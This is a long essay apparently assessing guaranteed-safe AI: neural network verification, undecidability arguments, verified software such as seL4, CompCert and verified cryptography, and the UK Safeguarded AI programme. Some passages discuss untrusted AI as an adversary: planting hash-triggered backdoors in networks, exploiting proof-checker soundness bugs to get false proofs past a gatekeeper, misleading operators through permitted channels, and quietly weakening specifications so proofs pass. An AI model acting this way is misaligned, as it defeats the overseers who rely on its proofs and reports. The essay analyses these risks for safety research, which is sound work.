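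Interval propagation is weak because it ignores how the numbers are related. Subtracting any x between 0 and 1 from itself always gives 0, but interval propagation treats the two copies of x as independent and gives a range from 0 − 1 to 1 − 0, or [−1, 1]. *Understanding Formal Reasoning Failures in LLMs as Abstract Interpreters* (2025) lists this inability to capture relationships between variables as a limitation of intervals. The limitation matters a great deal for networks because each unit feeds many units in the next layer, and their effects often partly cancel.

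The resulting error can grow from layer to layer. If an error of 0.001 doubles at each of 80 layers, it ends at 0.001 × 2⁸⁰, or about 10²¹, and the bound is still true but vacuous. If the same error grew by 5 per cent per layer, it would reach only about 0.05.

More precise methods keep track of where the numbers came from. A method based on shapes called zonotopes writes x as 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is an unknown between −1 and 1. Subtracting x from itself then gives exactly 0, because the e terms cancel. But a ReLU that might be on or off has a bend, and the method has to cover the bend with a straight band, which adds error. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook Omohundro recommends, researchers had applied such methods to networks of up to a million units. Most of that work concerned small changes to images.

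### Splitting the problem into cases

A verifier can remove the error at a ReLU by treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. For example, suppose a tiny network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1. The output is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. Interval propagation bounds each unit by 1 separately, so it can only bound the sum by 2. If the verifier handles positive and negative x separately, one unit is zero in each case, and the bound of 1 follows.

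Each further unit can double the number of cases. With 300 units there may be up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) on-off patterns, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A commenter on Dickson's essay who knew chip design suggested a suite of tests in which every unit is on at least once and off at least once. A handful of tests might achieve this for 300 units, but they would leave nearly all the patterns untried. The commenter agreed that such a suite would not be a proof.

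Verifiers can skip most of the on/off patterns. They first compute bounds to find units that stay on, or stay off, for every input in the range, since these need no splitting. If 280 of the 300 units are fixed in this way, about a million patterns remain, and the verifier can stop splitting a branch as soon as the bounds prove the property there.

There is no guarantee that enough units will settle. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete. This puts it among a large group of problems whose solutions are quick to check but which, most computer scientists believe, no method can solve quickly in every case. A benchmark in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, shows why, because it turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle consists of clauses such as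 "A or not B or C", and the solver must choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU unit can compute

*ReLU(1 − A − (1 − B) − C)*

which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Two more units per letter can detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. A puzzle with v letters and c clauses becomes a network with c + 2v hidden units, and an input that violates the network's specification is a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every puzzle of this kind.

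The theorem is about the worst case, such as networks built to encode logic puzzles, which nobody wants to deploy. Solvers routinely handle large formulas from chip design, even though solving such formulas is also hard in the worst case. How hard it is to verify useful networks is an empirical question.

### From collision avoidance to the 2026 competition

Katz and colleagues tried their method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 units in six layers, with five inputs describing the two aircraft and five outputs for the possible advisories. They checked ten properties. One limits how unfavourably the network may score the advice "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Some checks took seconds, others days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, the organisers allowed 116 seconds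 for each of 186 checks on the same networks.

The competition has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 sets. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (about 94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

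The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its makers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding assistant write it over two months, which supports the advocates' expectation that AI will speed up verification. But the 94 per cent success rate does not describe networks in general use, because researchers in the field propose the problems and the participating teams vote on which ones go into the main track.

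The problems vary widely in size:

| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple control systems | 1,000–4,000 | Safety conditions hold everywhere in a bounded space of two to six dimensions |
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | A sentence keeps its label when reworded |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice obeys ten rules |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | A picture keeps its label when each colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
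| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | A picture keeps its label when between one pixel and all of them change |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove something about a network. If only one pixel of the input can change, almost every unit in VGG-16 may stay either on or off, so a proof covering a narrow range of inputs to a huge network can be easier than one covering a broad range of inputs to a small network.

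Most of the properties are also local. They concern inputs close to one picture, and a proof for that picture doesn't carry over to another. The proof may show only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. The control systems are an important exception, because their proofs cover every state in the permitted space. They are the best evidence for Dalrymple's plan to verify controllers in particular domains, though his intended applications are much larger.

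The sentence classifiers come closest to a chatbot. One of them recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, which EU law requires chatbots to disclose. However, a separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input. The proof also applies only within a box drawn around the rewordings that the researchers generated, so it may not cover other rewordings.

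Transformers remain difficult to verify. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) mentions an early method for certifying them, called DeepT, and the 2026 competition report cites a preprint on verifying large GPT models. But the competition's transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification feasible. These transformers label about 60 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly. Some openly available language models have around a trillion parameters, more than 13 million times as many as the competition's transformers.

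Even with a much faster verifier, a local proof about one prompt and its close variants would cover almost none of the possible prompts. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 fragments. A global proof would cover all of them, but it would need a formal definition of a harmful reply.

### Errors in the verifiers and in the arithmetic

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that nobody has to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a short program can check the proof. But most of today's network verifiers are complicated programs that output only a verdict, so users have to trust the verifier.

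In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One experimental tool gave 955 such answers because of a late bug, another gave 94, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of requiring a checkable proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds. Some researchers already generate such proofs, so this weakness is probably temporary.

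In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds also objects that mathematicians reason about real numbers, while computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Hatfield-Dodds says that conclusions that ignore floating-point arithmetic are irrelevant to real models. In the comments under *Provably Safe AI*, he offered to bet, partly for this reason, that nobody would produce nontrivial bounds for all the popular machine-learning methods.

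The competition's organisers have run into the same problem. They acknowledge that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact arithmetic, and that a counterexample very close to a boundary may count as valid on one system but not on another. They now test every counterexample on one fixed version of the software.

"Irrelevant" seems too strong, since a verifier can include rounding error in its bounds. The developers of PyRAT, a competing tool, say it does this on ordinary processors. But rounding adds a little error at every layer, and in a deep network the accumulated error may be enough to make the bounds useless.

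### Proofs based on how a network works

Interval bounds and case splitting treat the weights as an arbitrary list of numbers. Someone who understood what the network had learned might find a much shorter proof, just as a mathematician can sum the numbers from 1 to 1,000 without adding them one by one. Tegmark and Omohundro put much of their hope in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithm inside a trained network.

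*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) compares 102 ways of proving a lower bound on the accuracy of very small transformers that had learned to pick the largest number in a short list. The simplest is to run the network on every possible list, which gives the exact accuracy. For lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, this takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs.

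A shorter proof uses the network's mechanism, which is roughly to attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. The prover can therefore check from the weights that the larger number in each pair gets more attention, and there are only 4,096 pairs. The prover then has to allow for the worst effect the other numbers in the list could have on the answer. As with x − x, some of these worst cases could never occur together, so the proven accuracy is lower than the true accuracy.

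Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tended to give looser bounds, and that a more faithful explanation of the mechanism gave a tighter bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends the method for grading explanations. If an explanation of a network is wrong or vague, the proof built on it will be long or its bound will be loose.

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. A trained network follows its algorithm only approximately, and its weights contain many small deviations with no pattern. Suppose 10,000 deviations each shift an output by 0.001. If their signs are random, the total shift will typically be about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't examine them individually must allow for all of them pointing the same way, for a total of 10. Examining each one makes the proof long again. Gross and colleagues suggest that heuristic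 estimates of typical behaviour might have to replace worst-case proofs.

The experiment succeeded on a tiny scale. The networks had one layer and lacked standard parts of a language model, and their task, finding the largest number in a list, can be specified in one line. The proofs also concern average accuracy, so a proof of 95 per cent accuracy over 16.8 million lists would allow up to about 840,000 failures, which an attacker could search for.

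### Undecidability

The objection from logic holds however fast computers become. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. The same limit applies to checking safety. For any program P, one can build a new program that runs P and then does something harmful. The new program is safe exactly when P never halts, so a checker that could classify every program as safe or unsafe would also solve the halting problem. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, uses this construction to argue that a general containment procedure is impossible.

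Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the undecidability of the halting problem to any property that concerns what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property. Sawsan Haider argues from the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem that complete control of advanced AI, meaning fully predicting what the AI does and having it meet every safety requirement, is unattainable.

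*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) uses a different argument to prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at the same time. It defines a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, as trusted if people assume that it is safe, and as an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human ability. In a simplified version of the proof, a program Q queries the AI system on whether Q runs forever. If the system answers yes, Q halts. Otherwise Q runs forever. A safe system can't answer yes, because the answer would be false, so Q does run forever. A person who trusts the system can work this out and give the correct answer, which the system can't do, so the system is not an AGI.

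The proof is neat, but it doesn't show much about practical safety. An AI that declines to answer one contrived question about itself has not harmed anyone, and one could construct a similar question for a person. The paper notes that real deployments may rely on less strict definitions.

Omohundro replied under Dickson's essay that engineers can design their systems to be verifiable, which is a good answer to the undecidability results. Turing's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that the whole-number division program halts. It only means that a checker must sometimes return "don't know", and a gatekeeper can refuse to run any program that gets that result. Some safe programs will then never run, but the theorem won't cause the gatekeeper to let an unsafe one through.

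A single pass through a neural network has a fixed number of steps, so it always halts. The theorems become more relevant when an AI agent runs in a loop with growing memory, or writes new programs and executes them. Even then, engineers can limit the number of steps or demand a proof for each new program. Another commenter asked whether the behaviour of strong AI could still be verified if there were no shortcut to predicting it. Omohundro answered that the infrastructure should refuse any request that comes without a proof from the AI itself.

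However, decidable problems can still be too hard to solve in practice. Omohundro himself mentioned cryptographic hash functions, which are short programs with very unpredictable outputs. Suppose a network behaves well unless a hash of its input equals one particular 256-bit number. The network is finite and always halts, so the question of whether a 256-bit input can make it misbehave is decidable. But proving that none can may require trying all 2²⁵⁶ of them. A saboteur might plant such a trigger, though an honest designer would not.

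### What verifiable design costs

The reply about design therefore depends on whether engineers can build networks that are both verifiable and useful. One benchmark in the 2026 competition shows that design matters. It uses a network rewritten to compute exactly the same function with fewer units that stay on or stay off, which makes the same property harder to prove. If equivalent networks can differ this much, engineers should be able to look for ones that are easier to verify.

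Researchers already train networks to be easier to verify, but these networks are less accurate. The competition report describes one such image classifier, which correctly labels 83.5 per cent of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. For 66.0 per cent, the winning tool can also prove that the label survives a change of up to 2/255 in each colour value. For changes of up to 8/255, a similar network labels 57.2 per cent correctly, and the proof succeeds for 35.5 per cent. Ordinary networks exceed 95 per cent accuracy on the same pictures. About 5 per cent of the 60,000 checks on six of the specially trained networks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds each.

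A loss like this could be acceptable in a controller whose job is simple. It would be a serious handicap for a general-purpose model.

### Whether every safe system has a safety proof

In their 2023 paper, Omohundro and Tegmark used Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that a safety property without a proof must have a violation. Omohundro repeated the point under Dickson's essay, writing that "if the system is actually safe, there is a proof of that".

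The general claim has a counterexample. Most mathematicians work, at least implicitly, within ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. A program could list every possible proof in ZFC, one after another, and check whether each ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. If it ever found one, it would open a valve and flood a town. Otherwise it would keep searching.

Nearly all mathematicians believe that ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, is consistent. If it is, the valve never opens and the program is safe. But proving this in ZFC would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent, which, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC cannot do unless it is inconsistent.

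This doesn't contradict the completeness theorem, which concerns statements that are true in *every* model of the axioms, meaning every mathematical structure that satisfies them. ZFC has unintended models with extra "whole numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. In some of these models, the program finds a contradiction after an infinitely large number of steps. That can never happen on a real machine, but it means the safety claim isn't true in every model. Omohundro stated the theorem correctly but applied it to statements that are true of the system, which may not be true in every model.

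Adding the consistency of ZFC as a new axiom would make the proof easy. But people would have to accept that axiom without a proof from the old ones, and the same problem would arise for the enlarged theory.

Tegmark and Omohundro can answer that their argument assumes a computer with finitely many states, on which the search eventually runs out of memory. With this assumption the claim holds up, but it is much less useful. A machine with one gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, a number with about 2.4 billion digits. A proof that went through every state would not fit in the universe, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a shorter one.

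Omohundro acknowledges that proofs about complex systems can be large, and concludes that engineers should design for verification. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't follow from Gödel. The size of such proofs also weakens the argument that proof is the only path, because a system may be safe for reasons that nobody can write down as a proof of manageable length. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a similar point from a sceptic, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. He suspected that the only AGI anyone could prove safe would be a fictitious design that needs an infeasible amount of computing power.

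### Checking the output instead of the network

Most advocates of GSAI would say that much of this difficulty is irrelevant, because a gatekeeper checks outputs rather than weights. Tegmark and Omohundro note that the short Metamath checker runs in time proportional to the length of the proof, so the size of the network makes no difference.

The undecidability results are also a much weaker objection here, because the gatekeeper doesn't have to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. Engineers have already proved things about ordinary software without any theory of the programmer's brain. This is a convincing answer to the claim that weights are intractable.

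This approach limits the AI to tasks whose outputs can be proved correct, such as sorting a list or writing a program to a precise specification. A network's report that a medical scan shows a tumour cannot be proved correct, because no formal definition of a tumour exists in terms of pixels. Developers train networks for such tasks because nobody knows how to write the rules down. Hatfield-Dodds expects these tasks to leave "a residual" of risks that need some other kind of safety work.

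Dalrymple and colleagues hope that their approach can remain competitive with AI that has no guarantees. This looks plausible for writing software, because AI has become much better at finding proofs, but it is harder to see how it could be true for diagnosis, translation or conversation.

The gatekeeper can itself depend on neural networks. A self-driving car's distance rule can rely on a perception network, and a specification can use a network to define "harmed". In both cases, the proof about the output depends on how the network handles unfamiliar inputs. Engineers then need either an estimate from testing or a proof about the network's weights, which the gatekeeper was meant to make unnecessary.

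## Verified software in use

A gatekeeper that requires a proof with every program is practical only if people can prove useful properties of real software. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* cites two successes, the seL4 operating-system kernel and HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Critics see the same projects as evidence of how little a proof can cover. People have used, tested and attacked several verified systems for years, so there is now a record of which parts failed.

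### The seL4 kernel

A kernel has full control of the machine, so one fault in it can defeat every other protection. seL4 is a microkernel, which keeps only the essential functions and leaves the rest, including device drivers, to ordinary programs. *seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, with a proof that covers about 7,500 lines of the C.

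They proved functional correctness, meaning that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows. The proof goes through an intermediate design that is detailed enough to run:

*behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours of the design ⊆ behaviours the specification allows*

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. If the specification never allows the kernel to crash, the C code can't crash it either. The proof also rules out endless loops in the kernel and buffer overflows, which write past the end of a memory area and may let an attacker in.

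Secrecy doesn't carry over from specification to code so easily. Suppose a specification lets a function return either 0 or 1. A function that returns one bit of somebody's password meets it. The seL4 team therefore had to remove such open choices from the specification before proving confidentiality. This took 18.5 person-months, nearly as long as the confidentiality proofs themselves, according to Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. They also give the labour for the kernel and its correctness proof:

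| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Writing the formal specification and design | 0.5 |
| Building proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Proving that the kernel meets the specification | 11 |

The seL4 proof filled about 3,500 printed pages, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel. The total cost was $362 per line of code, and Klein and colleagues estimated that a second kernel would cost $127 per line. At that rate, a system of 30 million lines, roughly the size of Linux, would cost about $3.8 billion. The real figure would probably be higher, because many properties must hold across the whole kernel and a change in one place can force engineers to redo proofs elsewhere. One large set of new features took several person-months to build and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.

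Student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 faults in the C code before the proof uncovered another 144, many of them typos or misreadings of the design. The seL4 project says that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since the team finished the proof in 2009. This is the project's own account, but it also acknowledges that developers have found small faults in every kind of code or hardware behaviour that the proof assumes is correct.

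### Secrets that leak through timing

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists those assumptions, including that about 340 lines of assembly code on one type of processor and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware works as its formal model predicts. Rowhammer breaks the hardware assumption. The list used to include the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, but on some processors the team has since proved that the machine instructions match the C.

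The confidentiality proof also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel. The seL4 team acknowledges that this is false, because the proof doesn't cover timing.

In January 2018, researchers announced two attacks, Meltdown and Spectre, that made this gap important. A modern processor saves time by predicting which instructions it will need and running them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but any data it fetched stays in a small, fast memory called the cache. An attacker can make the processor read a secret byte early and use it to choose which of 256 memory locations to load. The attacker then times a read from each location. The fastest read is from the location already in the cache, and that location's number is the secret byte.

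On affected processors, Meltdown let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory in this way, however well written the kernel was. The seL4 developers had to add a defence. Their proofs of correct behaviour still held, and so did their confidentiality theorem, because its model never included the cache's effect on timing. But a customer who took "proved confidential" to mean that no secret could leak would have been wrong. seL4 is one of the most carefully verified programs in the world, and it still had this model gap, which its developers had stated openly.

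### Random tests of the CompCert compiler

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues verified in the proof assistant Coq. They proved that any compiled program CompCert produces behaves in a way its source program allows. The proof covers only source programs whose behaviour the C language defines, so it gives no protection against errors such as reading past the end of an array. In 2009, Leroy estimated that the work took about 42,000 lines of Coq and three person-years.

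In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, and compared the results of compiling the same programs with different compilers. They found more than 325 bugs across the compilers they tested, including the widely used GCC and LLVM.

CompCert also had faults, including six in its front end, which the proof did not then cover. One was an error in determining whether a comparison should allow for negative numbers. Two more faults came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction that doesn't exist, though the next tool in the chain rejected it. Yang and colleagues also saw the compiler itself crash a few times.

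Leroy extended the proof to cover more of the front end. The researchers then tested the new version for about six years of processor time and found no case where it produced wrong code. They had found such errors in every other compiler they tested, so this result is strong evidence for verification.

### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that must stay consistent when messages arrive late or a machine fails. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three distributed research systems with formal proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 faults by testing the systems and reading their code.

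"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (2017) reported 16 bugs in three verified systems. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects each system to the network, the disk and other software. Three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None were in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, which are notoriously hard to get right. But some of the bugs could still crash a server or return wrong results to users.

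### The helicopter in HACMS

HACMS tried to show that such methods could protect a whole vehicle. At the start of the programme, professional attackers easily took control of a small drone. The engineers then rebuilt its software in programming languages that rule out many memory errors. They later used seL4 to separate the software of Little Bird, an unmanned Boeing helicopter, into compartments. In 2015, the attackers had six weeks and access to one compartment, but they could not reach the flight controls from it.

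The compartment could contain ordinary, unverified software, because the safety of the other compartments depended on the kernel that separated them. This is encouraging for plans to confine an untrusted AI, but seL4 controls only which memory and devices a program can use. An AI in such a compartment could still send its operator a misleading message through a permitted channel.

The test showed that one team could not break in within six weeks, which is a weaker result than Ammann's claim that the programme established the feasibility of eliminating all exploitable bugs. No one proved that the helicopter would stay in the air. Trustworthy Systems says verified systems of this kind cost $200 to $400 per line of code, which helps explain why they have remained rare.

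### Programs and proofs written by AI

Advocates expect AI to remove most of that cost by writing both the program and its proof. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark called this "vericoding" and reported success rates of 82 per cent in the programming language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. The figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote. The paper tested nine language models on more than 2,000 tasks in each language, usually with five attempts per task.

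| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Rust, with the tool Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Tegmark's figures, in the last column, are a reasonable measure for a developer who can afford to run all nine models, since the proof checker will identify any solution that works. They are less suitable for showing progress. Tegmark also said that success at the easier task of proving existing Dafny code had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year, but the 68 per cent was one model's score and the 96 per cent was the combined score of several. The best single model had reached 89 per cent, which is still a large improvement.

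Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successes by hand and found that about 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak and another 15 per cent had specifications badly translated from another language. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the AI had proved something other than what the task's author intended.

These results are a year old, and AI systems now handle harder problems. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe using AI to prove the correctness of cryptographic code already in production. *AxDafny* (2026) reports a system that wrote verified programs for 52 of 100 programming-contest problems of medium difficulty. When the researchers translated these programs into Python and ran the contest's own tests, only six passed. Another 44 ran out of time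 and two ran out of memory, but none failed by giving a wrong answer. Translation into Python may have slowed the programs down, but contest solutions must finish within a time limit, and the specifications, like the one for whole-number division, didn't include one.

### Ten agents and a compression program

In a larger example, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte gives back the original. A program that left the data unchanged would also meet this requirement, so a compression program needs other requirements too.

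*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that an AI agent, Claude, would not know that the code was verified. Claude then ran the program about 105 million times on altered inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code.

It did find two faults elsewhere. One was in lean-zip's archive reader, which had no proofs. A 156-byte file could specify a content size of several exabytes, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory.

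The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number the machine can hold, the sum overflows and becomes 23. The program then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read far more data into them. Bloch reported the same kind of mistake in Bentley's verified binary search. Every Lean proof about a running program depends on this runtime code being correct.

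### Faults in verified cryptography

Cryptographic libraries are probably the most widely used verified software. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, describes one such library, HACL*, which Firefox and Linux use. It has about 135,000 lines of code generated from a verified source and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years of use, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found faults in the connecting code, although it is only about 1 per cent of the total.

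Bhargavan works at Cryspen, whose newer library, libcrux, is the main subject of the dispute with Symbolic Software. In February 2026, he wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Kobeissi (2026) disputes this in *Verification Theatre*. By June, he had listed 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine of them in unverified code. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs.

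Part of the disagreement is about what counts as verified code. A proof does not rule out errors in the specification, but customers assume that verified code is free of them. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in a verified library from Amazon as in Cryspen's code, though he thought the two projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs. In *Verification Facade* (2026), he also argues that the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code for the proof assistant can produce a translation that differs from the original in ways that matter for security.

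Taken together, the four sets of tests show where the faults in verified systems were:

| System | Verified program | Specification | Proofs and tools | Unverified code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, 2011 (wrong or invalid output only) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Three distributed systems, 2017 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| libcrux and a related library, 2026 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| lean-zip, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

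None of the 39 faults was a mismatch between a verified program and its specification. A valid proof makes such mismatches impossible, so their absence mainly shows that the proofs were sound where they applied. The faults were concentrated in the parts that people still had to check by other means.

### False proofs that pass the checker

The proof checker is one of those places, and a gatekeeper depends on it whenever an untrusted AI writes the proofs. In July 2026, Lean's developers had to repair its kernel, the part that checks proofs, twice within a week. According to Lean's release notes (2026), Patrick Hulin found the first fault with help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

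The second was more serious. Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, reports that both Lean's kernel and a separately written checker called Nanoda accepted it. He used the fault in Lean's kernel to prove that 0 = 1. According to the notes from Lean (2026), Nanoda did not share this fault but had a different one, which Kumar exploited in the same proof.

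Both attacks need a malicious program to run inside Lean while it checks the proof, so they cast little doubt on the work of honest mathematicians. A gatekeeper, however, has to deal with an AI that may be dishonest. Two independent checkers protect well against accidents, but Kumar's proof shows that an attacker can look for a fault in each. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, expects more of this, and commented that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". The developers fixed the fault on the day they received the report. Faults would be easier to find in a much shorter checker, such as the one for Metamath.

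A proof can also look valid because somebody misreads the checker's report. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function for cutting up text that returned nothing by its logical definition but the whole text when Lean ran the compiled version. The two results contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault. Lean listed an extra assumption, that the compiler is correct, which a careful reader would have noticed.

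### What faster proving leaves to people

The labour figures for the seL4 kernel support the advocates of provable safety more than critics usually acknowledge. Of the project's 22.7 person-years, the formal specification and design took 0.5, while the proofs and the tools for them took 20. If AI had done all the work on the proofs and tools, the project would have needed less than three person-years.

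seL4's developers knew what a kernel should do and could write it down in months. Nobody can yet write such a specification for a chatbot or a biology laboratory, however many person-years they spend. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, welcomes having the machine check the answer while a person checks the question, but adds that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof. Checking the statement of a short mathematical theorem is fairly easy, but seL4's specification runs to thousands of lines, and the first proof step led to some 300 changes in it. About half of the changes in that step corrected mistakes, which the team found because people were working through the proof by hand. If an AI does this work, it will have to report such problems rather than quietly adjust the specification until the proof succeeds.

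Faster proving doesn't test the hardware assumptions or reveal a channel missing from the model. But it could help engineers shrink the unverified code, which contained most of the faults. That would considerably improve ordinary security, even if it didn't help define harm.

### Chip design as a test

Critics conclude from this record that verification works for narrow properties of small, closed systems, while advocates conclude that it removes whole classes of fault and is limited mainly by labour. Chip design is a good test of both views because chip companies have used formal verification for decades and can afford it.

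In 1994, users found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided numbers wrongly because a table in it was missing five entries. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million. Testing could never have covered every case, since there are 2¹²⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers, and a machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years. In 2023, engineers reported proving a divider of this kind correct in 7.5 hours of computing. Intel adopted formal methods after the Pentium fault, and in 2009 its engineers reported that proof had largely replaced testing for the part of the Core i7 processor that does the calculations.

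Engineers still rely heavily on simulation with random inputs to check a whole chip. A chip engineer who joined the debate over provable safety described this as the normal division of work, and doubted that AI could prove far more complex systems correct in time. The main obstacle is that each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states the chip can be in, so a search that works for a divider is infeasible for a processor.

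Omohundro replied that the usual tools search by brute force without using deeper mathematics. The engineers must have had reasons to think the whole chip would work, and he expects AI to turn those reasons into a formal proof. Another participant pointed out that engineers need to prove a result only once and can then assume it in other proofs. Both points are plausible, and progress in AI provers has made them more plausible. But if wages were the only limit, a company that lost $475 million to one fault would probably have bought a proof of the whole chip by now.

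The advocates would find it harder to blame Meltdown on a shortage of labour, because it also affected the Core i7, whose calculations Intel had proved correct. The proof did not cover what the processor leaves in its cache, so more work on the same proof would not have revealed the leak.

Formal methods became useful against such leaks once researchers had a property to prove. In 2019, a team that included Clark Barrett stated a general one, that secret data must not affect anything a program can observe, including timing. When they checked simple processor designs against this property, they found a kind of leak that nobody had described before.

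## The UK Safeguarded AI programme

In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to test provable safety in practice. ARIA wanted to show that people could use powerful AI in the physical world under mathematical guarantees, but the programme's new application projects are in cybersecurity. The change is useful evidence on whether researchers have had to limit provable safety to narrow domains, although ARIA's reasons were not all technical.

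### The original plan

In the programme's first thesis, Dalrymple wanted to show that the gatekeeper workflow could be "a viable, universal solution" for many valuable uses of AI. He divided the work into three technical areas, each aimed at a claim that sceptics make.

| Area | Sceptics' claim | Planned demonstration | What ARIA did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | A tool that lets experts who are not mathematicians model systems such as power grids and epidemics | Renamed it "Tooling" and enlarged it |
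| Machine learning | An AI that provably meets such a specification could not compete economically | A trained controller for a complex system, in simulation, with proven risk limits and better results than uncertified controllers | Cancelled it |
| Applications | Companies would use ordinary AI instead | A system in everyday use at a real organisation | Redirected it to cybersecurity |

For the final demonstration, Dalrymple promised a proof of concept in at least one domain, such as balancing an electricity grid or improving clinical trials, where full use would be worth billions of pounds. Although the demonstration would be narrow, he hoped it would help persuade the main players in AI to use superhuman systems only under proven safety limits.

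Dalrymple modelled this hope as a game. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. He argued that accepting the limits could be such an equilibrium if the world became resilient enough against rogue AI within 15 years, and if AI under the limits meanwhile yielded more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI.
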